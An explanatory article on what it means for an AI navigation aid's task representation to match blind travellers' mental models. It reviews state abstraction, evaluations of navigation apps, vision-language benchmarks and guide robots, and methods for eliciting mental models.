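# Testing whether an AI's task representation matches a user group's mental model

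## What does it mean for a machine's representation to match a mental model?

A machine that acts in the world, or advises someone who does, works from a description of its situation. A chess program keeps a list of pieces and squares, and a car's navigation system keeps roads, junctions and speeds. The person using the machine also has a description, which may divide up the same situation quite differently. Designers sometimes claim that a system represents the task the way its users do. If it does, people should find it easier to predict and correct. But the claim is so vague that two designers can make it about very different machines and both be right in some sense.

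Navigation aids for blind people are a good case for defining what it means for a machine's representation to match a mental model. Most designers of these aids can see, while their users organise space largely by touch, sound and memory. Researchers have studied for decades how blind people do this.

### States and abstractions

A task representation is the set of features and distinctions a machine uses to describe the situation it acts in. The current values of those features make up the machine's state. If a robot vacuum cleaner tracks only its position on a floor plan and its battery level, its state might be "by the sofa, 40% charged", and the state does not include the sofa's colour.

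Every representation leaves out some details. A state abstraction does this by treating different detailed situations as the same state. David Abel's dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), illustrates this with a hiker walking back to camp across a river. In a fine-grained description, every step or tilt of the head produces a new state. A coarser description has only six states, including the bridge, the camp and three stretches of wood west of the river. In this description, the state changes when the hiker reaches the bridge but not when a bird passes. Abel notes that six states would be far too few for some purposes.

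An abstraction is a function φ from detailed states to abstract ones, and φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) means that whatever chooses the action cannot tell s₁ from s₂. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) limits the harm this can do with a bound that Abel and colleagues proved in 2016. Q(s, a) is the long-run reward a machine can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards, and ε is the largest difference in Q-value for the same action between any two merged states. A machine that works from the merged states then loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)² compared with a perfect one, where γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. When γ is 0.9, the bound is 200ε, which is loose. When ε is 0, the bound is exact, and merging two states loses no reward if every action is worth the same in both.

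Nothing in this bound mentions people. A representation can be excellent by this measure and match no user's at all.

People also simplify, and how they do it depends on the task. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021), 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven visible obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The paper's model scores a simplified description by the usefulness of the resulting plan minus the number of obstacles included, so an obstacle is included only if knowing about it improves the route. The ratings were in line with the model, as was recall in another experiment with 78 people, where some of the obstacles that mattered were far from the best path. Memory afterwards is only indirect evidence of what people had in mind while planning, and a maze on a screen is easier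 to take in than a building. Still, if a person's description of a place depends on where they are going, a claim that a machine's representation matches it has to specify the task as well as the user group.

### Two mental models

A mental model is a person's simplified internal account of something, used to reason and act. Researchers use the term in many senses. In one definition, which *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) takes from work by Morris and Rouse in 1985, people use a mental model to describe the aims of a task, explain how a system functions, observe the surroundings and predict what comes next. This definition combines a mental model of the task with a mental model of the system. The first is a person's account of the job and its surroundings, such as where the lifts are and how to tell that you have passed them. The second is a person's account of what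 the machine does, can do and gets wrong. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) makes much the same distinction between a "task model" and an "equipment model", which covers how the AI works.

A person's mental model of the task can be accurate while their mental model of the AI is wrong, or the reverse. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, describe a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore, a list of files for version-control software to skip. This programmer may know the project perfectly, including which files hold secrets, and still send those secrets to an outside company by using the agent. A blind traveller may have the opposite problem if she knows exactly how her navigation aid behaves, including that it misses glass doors, but believes that the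 lifts are on the wrong side of the building. She will correctly predict every announcement the aid makes but still walk the wrong way to the lifts.

A user's model of the task is easy to confuse with her model of the machine when the machine is also her main source of information about the place. *CORAL* (Kanchi, So and Gajos, 2026) describes this problem for blind and low-vision people who use screen readers, software that reads a display aloud piece by piece. When something a user expects does not turn up, she may be unable to tell whether it is absent or the software has failed to expose it. Similarly, when a navigation aid is silent, there may be no obstacle, or the aid may have missed one. Even a perfect model of the task will not resolve this ambiguity, because the user also needs to know how the machine behaves.

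The claim that a machine represents a task as its users do is about the users' mental model of the task. Whether users then understand the machine better is a separate hypothesis that needs its own evidence. Good teamwork does not prove a match either. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, distinguish human mental models, machine representations and the visible compatibility of human and machine actions. They point out that people who read a shared document differently can still cooperate over it.

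### What a blind traveller knows about a place

Orientation and mobility (O&M) is the profession and research field concerned with how blind and low-vision people know where they are and travel safely. Giudice and Long's textbook chapter *Establishing and Maintaining Orientation* (2024) defines mobility as detecting obstacles and moving safely past them, and orientation as knowing the distance and direction of the things around you and keeping track of them as you move. A person's knowledge of places and how they relate in space is called a cognitive map, although it has gaps and distortions. Route knowledge is knowing the sequence of steps and landmarks between two places. Configurational knowledge, which Giudice and Long call survey knowledge, is knowing where places lie relative to one another. Someone who has learned the way from a door to a desk, and from the desk to the lifts, needs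 configurational knowledge to go straight from the door to the lifts or to work out a detour. Giudice and Long find inconsistent evidence for the view, held by some researchers, that people blind from birth rely mostly on route knowledge. Some early-blind people are among the best performers, so a designer cannot infer from a diagnosis how a person organises space.

### A hotel lobby, stored twice

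Giudice and Long give the hotel lobby as an example of a place that can lack outside cues. A traveller crossing the open floor then estimates her position from her own steps and turns, a method called dead reckoning. Her errors add up, and she may veer without noticing.

Suppose a blind woman with a long cane enters a lobby that measures 20 metres from west to east and 15 from south to north. She comes in from the street at the south-west corner, facing east, with the south wall within reach on her right. The reception desk is at the far end of that wall, in the south-east corner, and the lifts are in the north-east corner. The floor in the middle is bare stone. She has two navigation aids, and each has a representation of the lobby and her position in it.

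Machine A stores the floor as a grid of 1,200 half-metre squares. Each square has a penalty, which is low for open floor, somewhat higher beside a wall or an object, and prohibitive where something stands. The machine's state is the square she occupies and the direction she faces, and it searches for the path with the lowest total penalty.

Machine B stores a graph, which is a set of points with links between them. The points are landmarks and places where she has to make a decision, namely the door, the desk and the lifts. Two points are linked only if there is a physical edge she can follow between them. The south wall links the door to the desk, and the east wall links the desk to the lifts, but there is no direct link from the door to the lifts. The machine's state is the point or link she is on and her direction of travel.

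A woman who uses a cane asks two machines how to get to a desk. Both answer "Forward 20 metres", so a listener couldn't tell from the answer which machine had spoken. She expects the wall to stay on her right until her cane meets the desk, and this can happen with either machine.

Then she starts again from the door and asks for directions to the lifts. Machine A answers, "Turn left 37 degrees, forward 25 metres", which takes her straight across the middle. Machine B answers, "Forward, wall on your right, to the desk. Turn left, wall on your right, to the lifts", a route of 35 metres. Suppose she thinks of the lobby as walls with places along them. Machine B's instruction lists what she should meet, in order, and each thing she meets confirms that she is on course. Machine A's instruction takes her away from the wall, and she may well expect to find something there, perhaps a rail or the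 edge of a carpet. When her cane finds only stone, she can't tell whether she has veered, the machine is wrong, or everything is fine. An error of 10 degrees in her first turn would put her more than four metres off at the far side.

A different traveller, who knows the layout well and listens for the lift chime, might find Machine A's route obvious and Machine B's ten metres longer than necessary, so neither machine matches "blind users" in general.

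### Four claims

"The representation matches" can mean at least four things, and each needs a different observation to refute it.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it in the lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Same vocabulary | The interface uses the user's terms | The aid announces "37 degrees" to someone who thinks in walls and landmarks |
| Same distinctions | Machine and user agree on what counts as one situation or two | She treats "wall within reach" and "wall out of reach" as different situations, and the machine has no feature that separates them |
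| Same relations | They agree on how situations connect | The machine has the lifts one step from the door; for her the desk comes in between |
| Same use | The shared distinctions and relations drive the choice of action, in the same way | Someone switches the machine's record from "within reach" to "out of reach", and its instruction stays the same |

A programmer could easily make Machine A announce "wall on your right" whenever there is one, while it still planned in squares exactly as before. Conversely, Machine B would fail on vocabulary if it announced "proceed along link 2", even if its underlying representation matched the users' mental model. Wording is therefore weak evidence of whether the representations match. The claims about distinctions, relations and use, by contrast, build on each other, since two parties can hardly agree on how situations connect if they disagree about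 what the situations are.

It is hard to decide which distinctions a machine "has". Machine A does not store "wall within reach", but a few lines of code could work it out from the neighbouring squares. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a rule for neural networks. A network contains a model of some aspect of the world if a simple function can recover that aspect from the network's internal activity. The researcher must fix in advance what counts as simple (often, linear). Without that limit the claim means little, because a complicated enough function could compute the aspect itself. The rule also requires that no equally simple function can recover the same aspect from the raw input, since otherwise the network has learned nothing. A designer who says that Machine A shares the traveller's distinctions should also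 state how much extra computing is allowed.

A machine's representation can be coarser or finer than a user's mental model. Machine B merges every position along the south wall into one state, but the traveller distinguishes those positions if she counts her paces. Machine A separates hundreds of positions that she may never tell apart.

Merging states can break the relations between them even when the merger looks harmless. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a five-state example in which an abstraction merges states 2a and 2b, although 2a leads to state 3 and 2b to state 4. After the merger, what comes next depends on how the machine got there, which the merged state doesn't record. Similarly, a lobby might have two carpet edges that feel identical to someone using a cane, one leading to the lifts and the other to the bar. A machine that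 represents both as "carpet edge" matches what the person feels but can't predict where they will end up, whereas the person can if they remember which way they came.

Use is the hardest to establish because a network can contain a representation that doesn't affect its output. Li and colleagues imagine a network whose internal activity has two parts, where one contains a good model of the world but the output depends only on the other. Researchers could read out that model, but it would not explain the network's behaviour. To test for use, they need to change the representation and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues cite a network trained on product reviews, in which one unit tracked whether the writer was pleased. When researchers held that unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text.

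Two parties can also act on the same thing in opposite ways. Machine A adds a penalty for squares beside walls, while cane users often seek out the boundaries that sighted people steer them away from. Raman and colleagues count a concept as relevant to decisions if removing it would make an agent confuse states that call for different actions. "Beside a wall" might pass that test for both the machine and the traveller, even though they would act differently there.

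A dispute over a model of Manhattan suggests that an observer can't tell from a machine's instructions alone whether its representation matches a mental model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on turn-by-turn taxi directions. The one they trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But when they gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. They also tested whether the models allowed the same continuations for two routes that end at the same corner and are bound for the same destination. A model trained on random routes passed this test only half the time, although it told different situations apart almost perfectly. They concluded that the models' maps were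 incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the inside of the random-wandering model and found a good map. They could read the taxi's position from the model with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they overwrote that position with a different one, the model chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with none without the edit. Even when a pair of routes had failed the sameness test, the model had placed the taxi at the same corner for both. Its errors came later, when it lost track of the taxi's position in long and unusual rides, and strengthening the correct position signal removed many of them.

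In the model trained on shortest routes, only 12.7% of intersections met the same 90% standard. This model gave near-perfect directions despite its poor map, while the model with the good map had produced the garbled streets. This is strong evidence against inferring a match or a mismatch from directions alone. Researchers can look inside a machine and edit what they find, but they have no such access to the traveller, so they have to infer her mental model from what she says and does.

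## What matches have been claimed for navigation aids, and what was tested?

Designers of navigation aids often build in assumptions about how blind people think about a journey. They then measure whether people arrive, how hard they find the journey, whether they like the instructions, or how they walk behind a robot. Good results can make an aid worth using, but they don't show that it represents the journey as its users do.

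### One format for every direction

Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit claim in *InSight*. They built an iPhone app for visually impaired pedestrians. The user wears the phone on her chest and hears it through open-ear headphones. It announces obstacles ("bicycle in two meters at eleven o'clock") and turns ("turn to two o'clock"), where twelve o'clock is straight ahead and each hour is 30 degrees. They argue that using one format for both gives the user "a single mental model for the whole journey". Otherwise, she might have to switch between "slightly left" for an obstacle and street names for the route.

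They had some evidence that users like clock directions, which many blind people know from O&M training. Before designing the app, they followed a man who had been blind from birth on a 500-metre walk to a place he had never visited. They interviewed him and wrote a questionnaire with his help. Five other people, three of them blind, then rated the importance of 15 possible features. Most preferred clock directions to "left" and "right", and clock directions were among the eight highest-rated features. Confirmation of passed landmarks, roughly what Machine B offers in the hotel lobby, was also rated but was not in the top eight. With only five respondents, these results are weak evidence.

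During the walk, the man kept asking whether he had reached the next crossing, and after one turn he said he no longer knew which way he was facing. Apparently "before the crossing" and "at the crossing" were different situations for him. But Zheng and colleagues used his remarks to choose features for the app and did not try to work out how he represented the route. On straight stretches, the finished app announces the distance in metres to the next turn.

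In the main evaluation, 21 visually impaired people who use white canes, only three of them blind, walked three unfamiliar routes of about 300 metres. They used Apple Maps on one route, an offline version of the app on another, and an online version on the third. The online version corrects the phone's position and heading by matching camera images to a map. Zheng and colleagues recorded whether people stopped within five metres of the destination, how far from it they stopped, how long they took, and how often they collided with something, asked for help or took a wrong turn. Questionnaires covered workload and usability. Both versions of the app led to more successful walks, less workload and better usability ratings than Apple Maps. The online version did best, with a success rate of 86% and a usability score of 75 out of 100.

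None of these measures, nor the ratings in the preliminary study, measured a mental model. The results also can't isolate the effect of clock directions, because both versions of the app used them and Apple Maps differs from the app in much more than its wording. Zheng and colleagues tested each condition in its own area so that people couldn't carry knowledge of a route over to the next condition. They matched the routes in length and number of turns, but a difference between the areas could still be mistaken for a difference between the aids. The natural comparison would have been with an otherwise identical version of the app that mixed its formats.

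At best, then, the evidence supports a shared vocabulary. Internally, the app uses the outlines of detected objects, a depth image, an estimated position and a route on a street map. It works out an obstacle's clock position only as a last step, from where the object appears in the picture. Machine A could do the same in the lobby without changing how it plans, although rounding its 37 degrees to eleven o'clock would leave the traveller about three metres from the lifts. It is also doubtful that the "single mental model" is a model of the task. Zheng and colleagues say the advantage is that the user has one format to learn instead of two, which mostly concerns her mental model of the system.

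### When the style is right and the directions are wrong

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can produce blind-friendly phrasing on request, so phrasing is even weaker evidence of a match. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores the style of an instruction separately from whether it meets the user's requirements. The benchmark contains 1,000 scenes reconstructed from video, with obstacles added, and covers five kinds of traveller: blind or visually impaired people, wheelchair users, humanoid robots, four-legged robots and drones. Its premise is that the same obstacle poses different problems for different travellers. A humanoid robot may be able to walk round a low barrier that is a high risk for a blind person and impassable in a wheelchair.

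Hu and colleagues want instructions for blind users to give distances in steps and directions as clock positions, mention risks and avoid visual descriptions. Their similarity score measures how closely an instruction resembles a target instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their success score is the share of instructions that meet every requirement, including giving the right number of steps, giving the right clock direction and not sending anyone down a blocked route.

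Among the seven models in the main comparison, Molmo2-8B wrote the instructions most similar to the target for blind users, with a similarity score of 0.781. Its success score was only 0.131, meaning it got at least one requirement wrong 87% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest success score, 0.436, and a slightly lower similarity score, 0.767. The similarity score is a weighted average, so an instruction can lose little for a single error that would send someone the wrong way. Newer commercial models do somewhat better. On a subset of 200 routes, Gemini 3.6 succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 42.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

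Hu and colleagues judged success by comparing the wording of the models' output with their requirements, and no blind person tried walking with the instructions. The information supplied to the models for blind users already included the distance to the goal in steps and hints about the clock directions of the goal and the obstacle. A model could therefore copy "two o'clock" without working out a direction from the image, so the phrase is almost no evidence of how the model represents the scene.

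One part of the benchmark is a useful test of whether a model distinguishes between travellers. Hu and colleagues showed each model the same scene for different travellers and checked whether it gave the right accessibility label: passable, passable with a detour, high risk or blocked. Idefics3-8B gave the right label for the humanoid robot and the wrong one for the blind user on 38.4% of routes, but Qwen3-VL-8B did so on only 2.2%. A correct label doesn't guarantee a correct instruction, though. Molmo2-8B gave the right label for blind users on 89% of routes, so most of its failures must have come from other requirements.

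Annotators assigned the labels by considering the size of the obstacle and the body of the traveller. Hu and colleagues argue that this work does not require lived experience of a disability, because the criteria are physical. Their argument is convincing for a wheelchair at a narrow gap, where the chair either fits or doesn't, but less so for a blind traveller at a low barrier, which she might regard as a danger or as a useful edge to follow with her cane. Hu and colleagues accept that people with lived experience would help to settle borderline cases between "high risk" and "blocked". Matching the labels means matching the annotators' distinctions, which may or may not be the users' own.

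A model and a user can also use the same word for different things. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, instructed models to give directions between nine and three o'clock, the half-circle in front of the user. Occasionally a model answered "8 o'clock" for something at the user's ten o'clock. They attribute this to the models reading the clock from the photograph instead of from where the user stands. In a photograph of a pavement, the ground a few steps ahead on the left appears at the lower left, where the 8 would be on a clock face laid over the picture.

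Kim, An and colleagues offer this as an observation and give no count of such errors. A traveller who turned to her own eight o'clock would turn 120 degrees to the left instead of 60, and would face partly backwards. One of the paper's sample answers, presented as an improved version, includes the step "Turn right in the 10 o'clock direction", although ten o'clock is on the left. An O&M instructor might use the same vocabulary, but the match fails on relations, because the model's layout of directions around the user's body differs from her own.

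### What blind people said about the instructions

Kim, An and colleagues also asked eight blind or low-vision people, over two rounds, to judge descriptions written by AI models. In the first round, six people rated how afraid a description would make them, whether they could act on it, whether it was sufficient and concise, and how good it was overall. They wanted a short overview followed by details, and preferred concrete directions and distances, in metres or steps, to stock warnings about cars and pedestrians. In the second round, four people strongly preferred descriptions that followed a template based on this feedback, and they favoured human-edited versions without knowing who had edited them.

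These preferences come from the right group of people, but they can't establish that the participants think in clock positions and steps, because the researchers had written both into their prompts before the first round.

Kim, An and colleagues used 25 sighted annotators to build a larger dataset. They recognised that a sighted person can't say how afraid a blind person would be, so they asked instead about things an annotator can check in a picture, such as hazards and invented objects. Sighted raters can confirm that a car is on the left, but not whether knowing this helps someone with a cane. Other evaluations use even fewer raters. In *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two graduate students judged whether directions from 2023 and 2024 models led to the right destination, by a good route, with warnings about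 obstacles. Such ratings can expose wrong directions, but they don't show how a blind person would organise the route.

Automatic scores seem to be no better as substitutes. Kim, An and colleagues tested several programs that rate how well a text fits an image. They compared the ratings with people's judgements using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. CLIPScore, a widely used program, had a correlation of 0.51 on one general set of photo captions, but −0.02 with the preferences of the blind and low-vision participants. The highest correlation with those preferences among the existing programs was 0.10. These correlations are uncertain because there were so few participants, but there is little sign that a description's fit to a picture predicts its value to a blind traveller.

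An earlier study, *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (Merchant, Anwar and colleagues, 2024), allows a direct comparison of sighted and blind raters. It took 48 photographs from a collection by blind photographers and gave each one a goal, such as finding the TV remote. The instructions came from four sources: sighted volunteers, GPT-4 Vision working from the photographs, a text-only version of GPT-4 working from the output of object detectors and similar programs, and a template, as in "The microwave is at the top left."

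Eight sighted people rated how useful the instructions would be to a blind person, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three blind people and one with low vision then rated how useful they found the instructions themselves.

| Source of the instructions | Mean rating, sighted people | Mean rating, blind and low-vision people |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted volunteers | 4.73 | 4.03 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 4.52 | 4.45 |
| Text-only GPT-4 | 4.24 | 3.97 |
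| Template | 1.96 | 2.00 |

The sighted raters put the human instructions first, and the blind and low-vision raters put GPT-4 Vision first. This reversal is weak evidence of a real difference, because the top three were within about half a point of each other, individual ratings varied by far more than that, and four people is a very small sample. Both groups clearly agreed that the template was nearly useless, perhaps because "top left" describes a position in a photograph, which doesn't tell anyone where to go. A usefulness rating also doesn't show why an instruction is useful, so it can't distinguish a matching representation from a lucky guess or a polite tone.

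The interviews that followed are more informative. Participants complained about instructions that relied on visual cues, such as "it's near the big sign". They wanted locations described relative to things they could reason about, so they found "the sponge is in the bottom right of the basin" helpful but not "the bench is to the right of the sign". Instructions to walk an exact number of feet frustrated them because the system couldn't tell them when they had covered the distance. "Walk until you reach the corner" would solve this problem.

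This is the closest these studies come to evidence about the distinctions users make. A traveller can tell with her cane whether she has reached the corner. It is much harder for her to tell 40 feet from 45, and an instruction that depends on that difference leaves her unsure whether she has arrived. Machine B's directions in the lobby avoid this problem.

It is also hard to reconcile with the other designs. InSight announces metres to the next turn, VLAN requires step counts, and participants in the study by Kim, An and colleagues asked for distances. But those participants were comparing distances with vague warnings, while the people Merchant and colleagues interviewed were comparing them with a corner. A number may well be better than "watch out for cars" and worse than an edge the traveller can feel, but none of these studies compared all three.

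Even if the interviews are right about the users, showing a match also requires evidence about the model. Merchant and colleagues did not examine whether GPT-4 represents a corner as the end of a stretch of walking or only produces a sentence with "corner" in it. They also included a rule in the text-only model's prompt against mentioning how many steps to take. When a model follows such a rule, its directions reflect the designers' guess about users and are not evidence of how the model represents the scene internally, if it does so at all.

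### A robot that leaves the route to its user

An assumption about users can also determine what information a machine has. In *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023) first read training materials and interviewed guide-dog users to learn how dogs and handlers work together. They concluded that the handler knows the way and gives cues such as "go straight" or "turn left", while the dog follows the path and avoids obstacles, usually without knowing the destination. If the handler asks for a turn too early, the dog is expected to find the next available turning, or to stop if there isn't one.

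Kim, Kothari and colleagues gave a guide dog's job to a four-legged robot with a rigid harness. The robot's state consists of depth images, readings from a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), its location relative to where it started, and the handler's current cue, which can be straight, left, right or stop. It has no destination and no list of landmarks. The handler keeps the route in her head, so the robot's representation doesn't need to match all of hers. The two need to agree only where the robot acts on her cues. For example, when she says "left", the robot should take the turning she means.

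The robot learned its job in simulation from a reward that depends mostly on what happens to the person:

rₜ = (dₜ − dₜ₋₁) − a · max(|θ* − θₜ| − b, 0) − cₜ − λ

Here dₜ is how far the person has travelled from the start, θₜ is the direction she faces, and θ* is the direction the cue calls for. The number b sets how large an error in direction can be without a penalty, and a sets how heavily larger errors count. The last two terms penalise collisions (cₜ) and time (λ). Turning into a wall brings no reward because the person makes no progress, so when a cue comes early, the reward favours carrying on to a real opening. In this way the researchers built what they had learned about handlers' mistakes into the robot's behaviour.

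To calculate the reward, the simulation needs to predict where the person will be after each of the robot's moves. The simplest approach is to assume that she always keeps the same position relative to the robot, as though the harness were welded to her. Kim, Kothari and colleagues proposed a "delayed harness" instead, in which she lags behind and then catches up:

oₜ₊₁ = α ôₜ₊₁ + (1 − α) ō

In this equation, ō is her usual position relative to the robot, and ôₜ₊₁ is where she would be relative to the robot if it had moved and she had not. Her predicted position, oₜ₊₁, is a weighted average of the two, and α sets how slowly she catches up. Suppose she normally walks one metre behind, the robot steps forward half a metre, and α is 0.6. If she stood still, she would be 1.5 metres behind. Her predicted distance is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3 metres, which means she has moved forward 20 centimetres.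 If α is 0, she keeps her usual position, as in the fixed model.

Three blind or low-vision people and six sighted people in eye masks followed the robot along short scripted paths while cameras tracked their movements. The researchers fitted the models to some of the walks and tested the predictions on others. When fitted separately to each person, the delayed harness had a root-mean-square error of 86.3, compared with 102.8 for a fixed offset. When the researchers used a single set of parameters for all nine people, the error of the delayed harness rose to 123.1, which was worse than that of the individually fitted offset. People differed in where they walked relative to the robot and in how quickly they responded to its turns.

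The choice of model also affected what the robot learned. A robot trained with a simulated fixed-offset person earned a reward of 5.96 with that kind of person and 4.27 with one who lagged. A robot trained with a lagging person earned 5.04 with that kind of person and 4.00 with a fixed-offset one. Each drop is roughly 25%. Real people lag, so it is more practical to compare the two robots when both guide a lagging person. In that case, the robot trained with a fixed-offset person earned about 15% less.

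All of this tests how people follow the robot, not how they think. The equation predicts where someone's body will be a moment later, and two handlers could lag behind the robot in exactly the same way even if one knows the whole building and the other knows only that she should turn left soon. The data are also limited because two-thirds of the people who supplied them were sighted and wore masks. In the trial on the real robot, a sighted person in an eye mask completed three indoor routes of 121 to 146 metres without a collision. The robot coped with turn cues that came early or late, which suggests that it can tell an available turning from a blank wall well enough to act on the difference. This is some evidence that the robot uses a distinction its user also makes, although the user in these demonstrations didn't belong to the intended group.

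The robot's four cues cover fewer commands than real handlers use. Kim, Kothari and colleagues note that guide-dog users also give commands such as "find an elevator". These users evidently consider a lift a kind of place worth naming, but the robot has no cue for it. Its depth images may contain enough information to recognise a lift, but it was not trained to treat one differently from any other doorway.

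A later robot improves on predicting how people follow by measuring it instead. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (Golemo, Moniz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that keeps the same division of labour but has sensors in the joint of its handle to track the handler's position as she walks. The robot combines her position with walkable ground, obstacles and pedestrians in an overhead map, which its navigation software uses to choose each movement. In obstacle courses, the robot moved more smoothly and caused fewer collisions for the handler than a conventional planner did.

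Golemo and colleagues call the map "human-interpretable". There is little doubt that the map affects behaviour, because the navigation software receives it as input. But it is easiest to interpret for a sighted engineer looking at a picture from above. Only research with handlers could establish whether a blind handler also divides a pavement into walkable ground, obstacles and pedestrians, or mainly into edges she can follow and places where they stop.

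## How can a person's mental model be measured?

To find out whether a blind handler divides a pavement into edges or into obstacles, a researcher has to get the handler's mental model into a form that other people can examine, which psychologists call elicitation. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) borrows Donald Norman's distinction between a user's mental model of a system and a researcher's model of that mental model. Elicitation produces only the second, and a researcher may get quite different versions from the same person depending on how she asks.

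### Talking

The obvious way to measure a mental model is to interview the person. A researcher studying how travellers think about the hotel lobby could begin with "Tell me about this place" and follow up on whatever the traveller mentions. She could also ask everyone the same questions in the same order, which makes the answers easier to compare. Either way, she then has to code the answers into concepts and relations.

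An interview can uncover a distinction a designer would not have guessed. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) cites a study of air traffic controllers who thought about their task in terms of the separations between aircraft rather than each aircraft's position. A list of every plane's coordinates would contain the same information, but not in the form the controllers used.

But questions can also suggest ideas that people didn't already have. For example, Andrews and colleagues point out that asking how fast a car can accelerate suggests that acceleration matters. Similarly, asking a traveller "How many metres is it to the desk?" may prompt her to estimate a distance she has never needed.

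In a think-aloud study, the traveller walks the route and says whatever is on her mind. The transcript records the order in which she notices things, which an interview afterwards may lose. Rouse and Morris consider such transcripts useful but far from conclusive. The transcripts show what people are thinking about but little about how they think, and putting a spatial image into words may distort it badly. A blind traveller's own voice may also drown out the echoes and chimes she is listening for.

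In teach-back, the traveller teaches the route as if to someone who has never been there, and the researcher notes which places, steps and warnings she includes. The method assumes that people teach the same knowledge they use themselves. She may instead repeat what her O&M instructor told her, or adapt the lesson to her listener. For example, she might tell a sighted listener about a desk "over on the right", but tell another cane user about the wall that leads to it.

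### Drawing, sorting and mapping

A drawing shows what a person includes and where she puts it. The method suits knowledge that is picture-like, as Rouse and Morris think mental models often are. But everything in a drawing needs a position, so someone who knows only that the lifts come after the desk has to guess where to draw them, and a researcher may mistake her guess for knowledge. Blind participants would need raised-line paper, or blocks to build a model with.

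In a card sort, the researcher writes the name of each thing on a card, in braille if necessary, and the participant puts the cards that belong together into piles. *Validating a method for mapping managers' mental models of competitive industry structures* describes a visual card sort as quick to administer and interpret. Because the result is a set of groups, the method assumes that the person thinks in categories with clear boundaries. It can also leave unclear why the participant grouped the cards that way. A traveller may put the south wall with the east wall because both are walls, even though she treats the south wall and the desk as one stretch of her route to the lifts.

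In concept mapping, participants link the concepts or put them in order themselves. The researcher doesn't have to derive a structure, but the method assumes that one exists. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* points out that people asked to arrange actions in a sequence must choose an order even for actions they do at the same time.

### Judging similarity

A researcher can also ask a person to rate how closely two things are related, often from 1 to 7, and repeat this for every pair. With n things there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five things need 10 ratings and twenty need 190. This method assumes that relatedness is a single quantity and the same in both directions. But a relation can hold in only one direction, as when the wall leads someone walking in from the street to the desk but not the reverse.

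In a triad judgement, the researcher names three things and asks which is the odd one out. This is easier than rating similarity on a scale, but the number of questions grows faster than it does with pairs. Five things make 10 triads, and twenty make 1,140. People also have to choose even when no two of the three belong together, and their reasons may change from one triad to the next. Given the south wall, the east wall and the lifts, a traveller could reject the lifts because they aren't a wall, or the south wall because it doesn't lead to the lifts.

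The repertory grid, an interview method from clinical psychology, asks a person what two of three items have in common that the third lacks. The answer is a contrast because, according to EduTechWiki's *Repertory grid technique*, a concept such as "good" exists only in opposition to "bad". For example, a traveller might say that she can follow the wall and the desk with her cane but has to listen for the lifts. An AI whose task representation matches hers may then need the same distinction between "can follow" and "have to listen for".

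All the sorting and rating methods require somebody to choose the items. Andrews and colleagues note that researchers can only measure what they think to ask about. If a sighted designer writes the cards and leaves out the lift chime, no later analysis can recover it. Participants could supply their own items, but that makes comparing one person with another hard. A sensible compromise is to interview some travellers first and use what they mention as the items for everyone else.

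### From ten answers to a structure

Suppose a researcher picks five features of the lobby: the door, the south wall, the desk, the east wall and the lifts. She tells the woman with the long cane, "You are walking from the door to the lifts", and asks her to pick the odd one out in each of the ten possible groups of three. Her answers in this example are invented.

| Triad | Odd one out | Pair left together |
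|---|---|---|
| Door, south wall, desk | Door | South wall and desk |
| Door, south wall, east wall | East wall | Door and south wall |
| Door, south wall, lifts | Lifts | Door and south wall |
| Door, desk, east wall | Door | Desk and east wall |
| Door, desk, lifts | Lifts | Door and desk |
| Door, east wall, lifts | Door | East wall and lifts |
| South wall, desk, east wall | East wall | South wall and desk |
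| South wall, desk, lifts | Lifts | South wall and desk |
| South wall, east wall, lifts | South wall | East wall and lifts |
| Desk, east wall, lifts | Lifts | Desk and east wall |

Each pair occurs in three triads. Its dissimilarity is the number of those triads, from 0 to 3, in which she did not leave the two together. She kept the south wall and the desk together every time, so their dissimilarity is 0. She never paired the door with the lifts, so theirs is 3. The full set of these numbers is a dissimilarity matrix:

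| | Door | South wall | Desk | East wall | Lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| South wall | 1 | – | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Desk | 2 | 0 | – | 1 | 3 |
| East wall | 3 | 3 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Lifts | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – |

Ratings produce the same kind of table once the researcher reverses the scale, so that high relatedness becomes low dissimilarity. A single card sort gives only zeros (same pile) and ones (different piles), so researchers often combine many people's sorts. If seven out of ten travellers put the desk and the lifts in different piles, the dissimilarity for the group is 0.7, which doesn't describe any one traveller.

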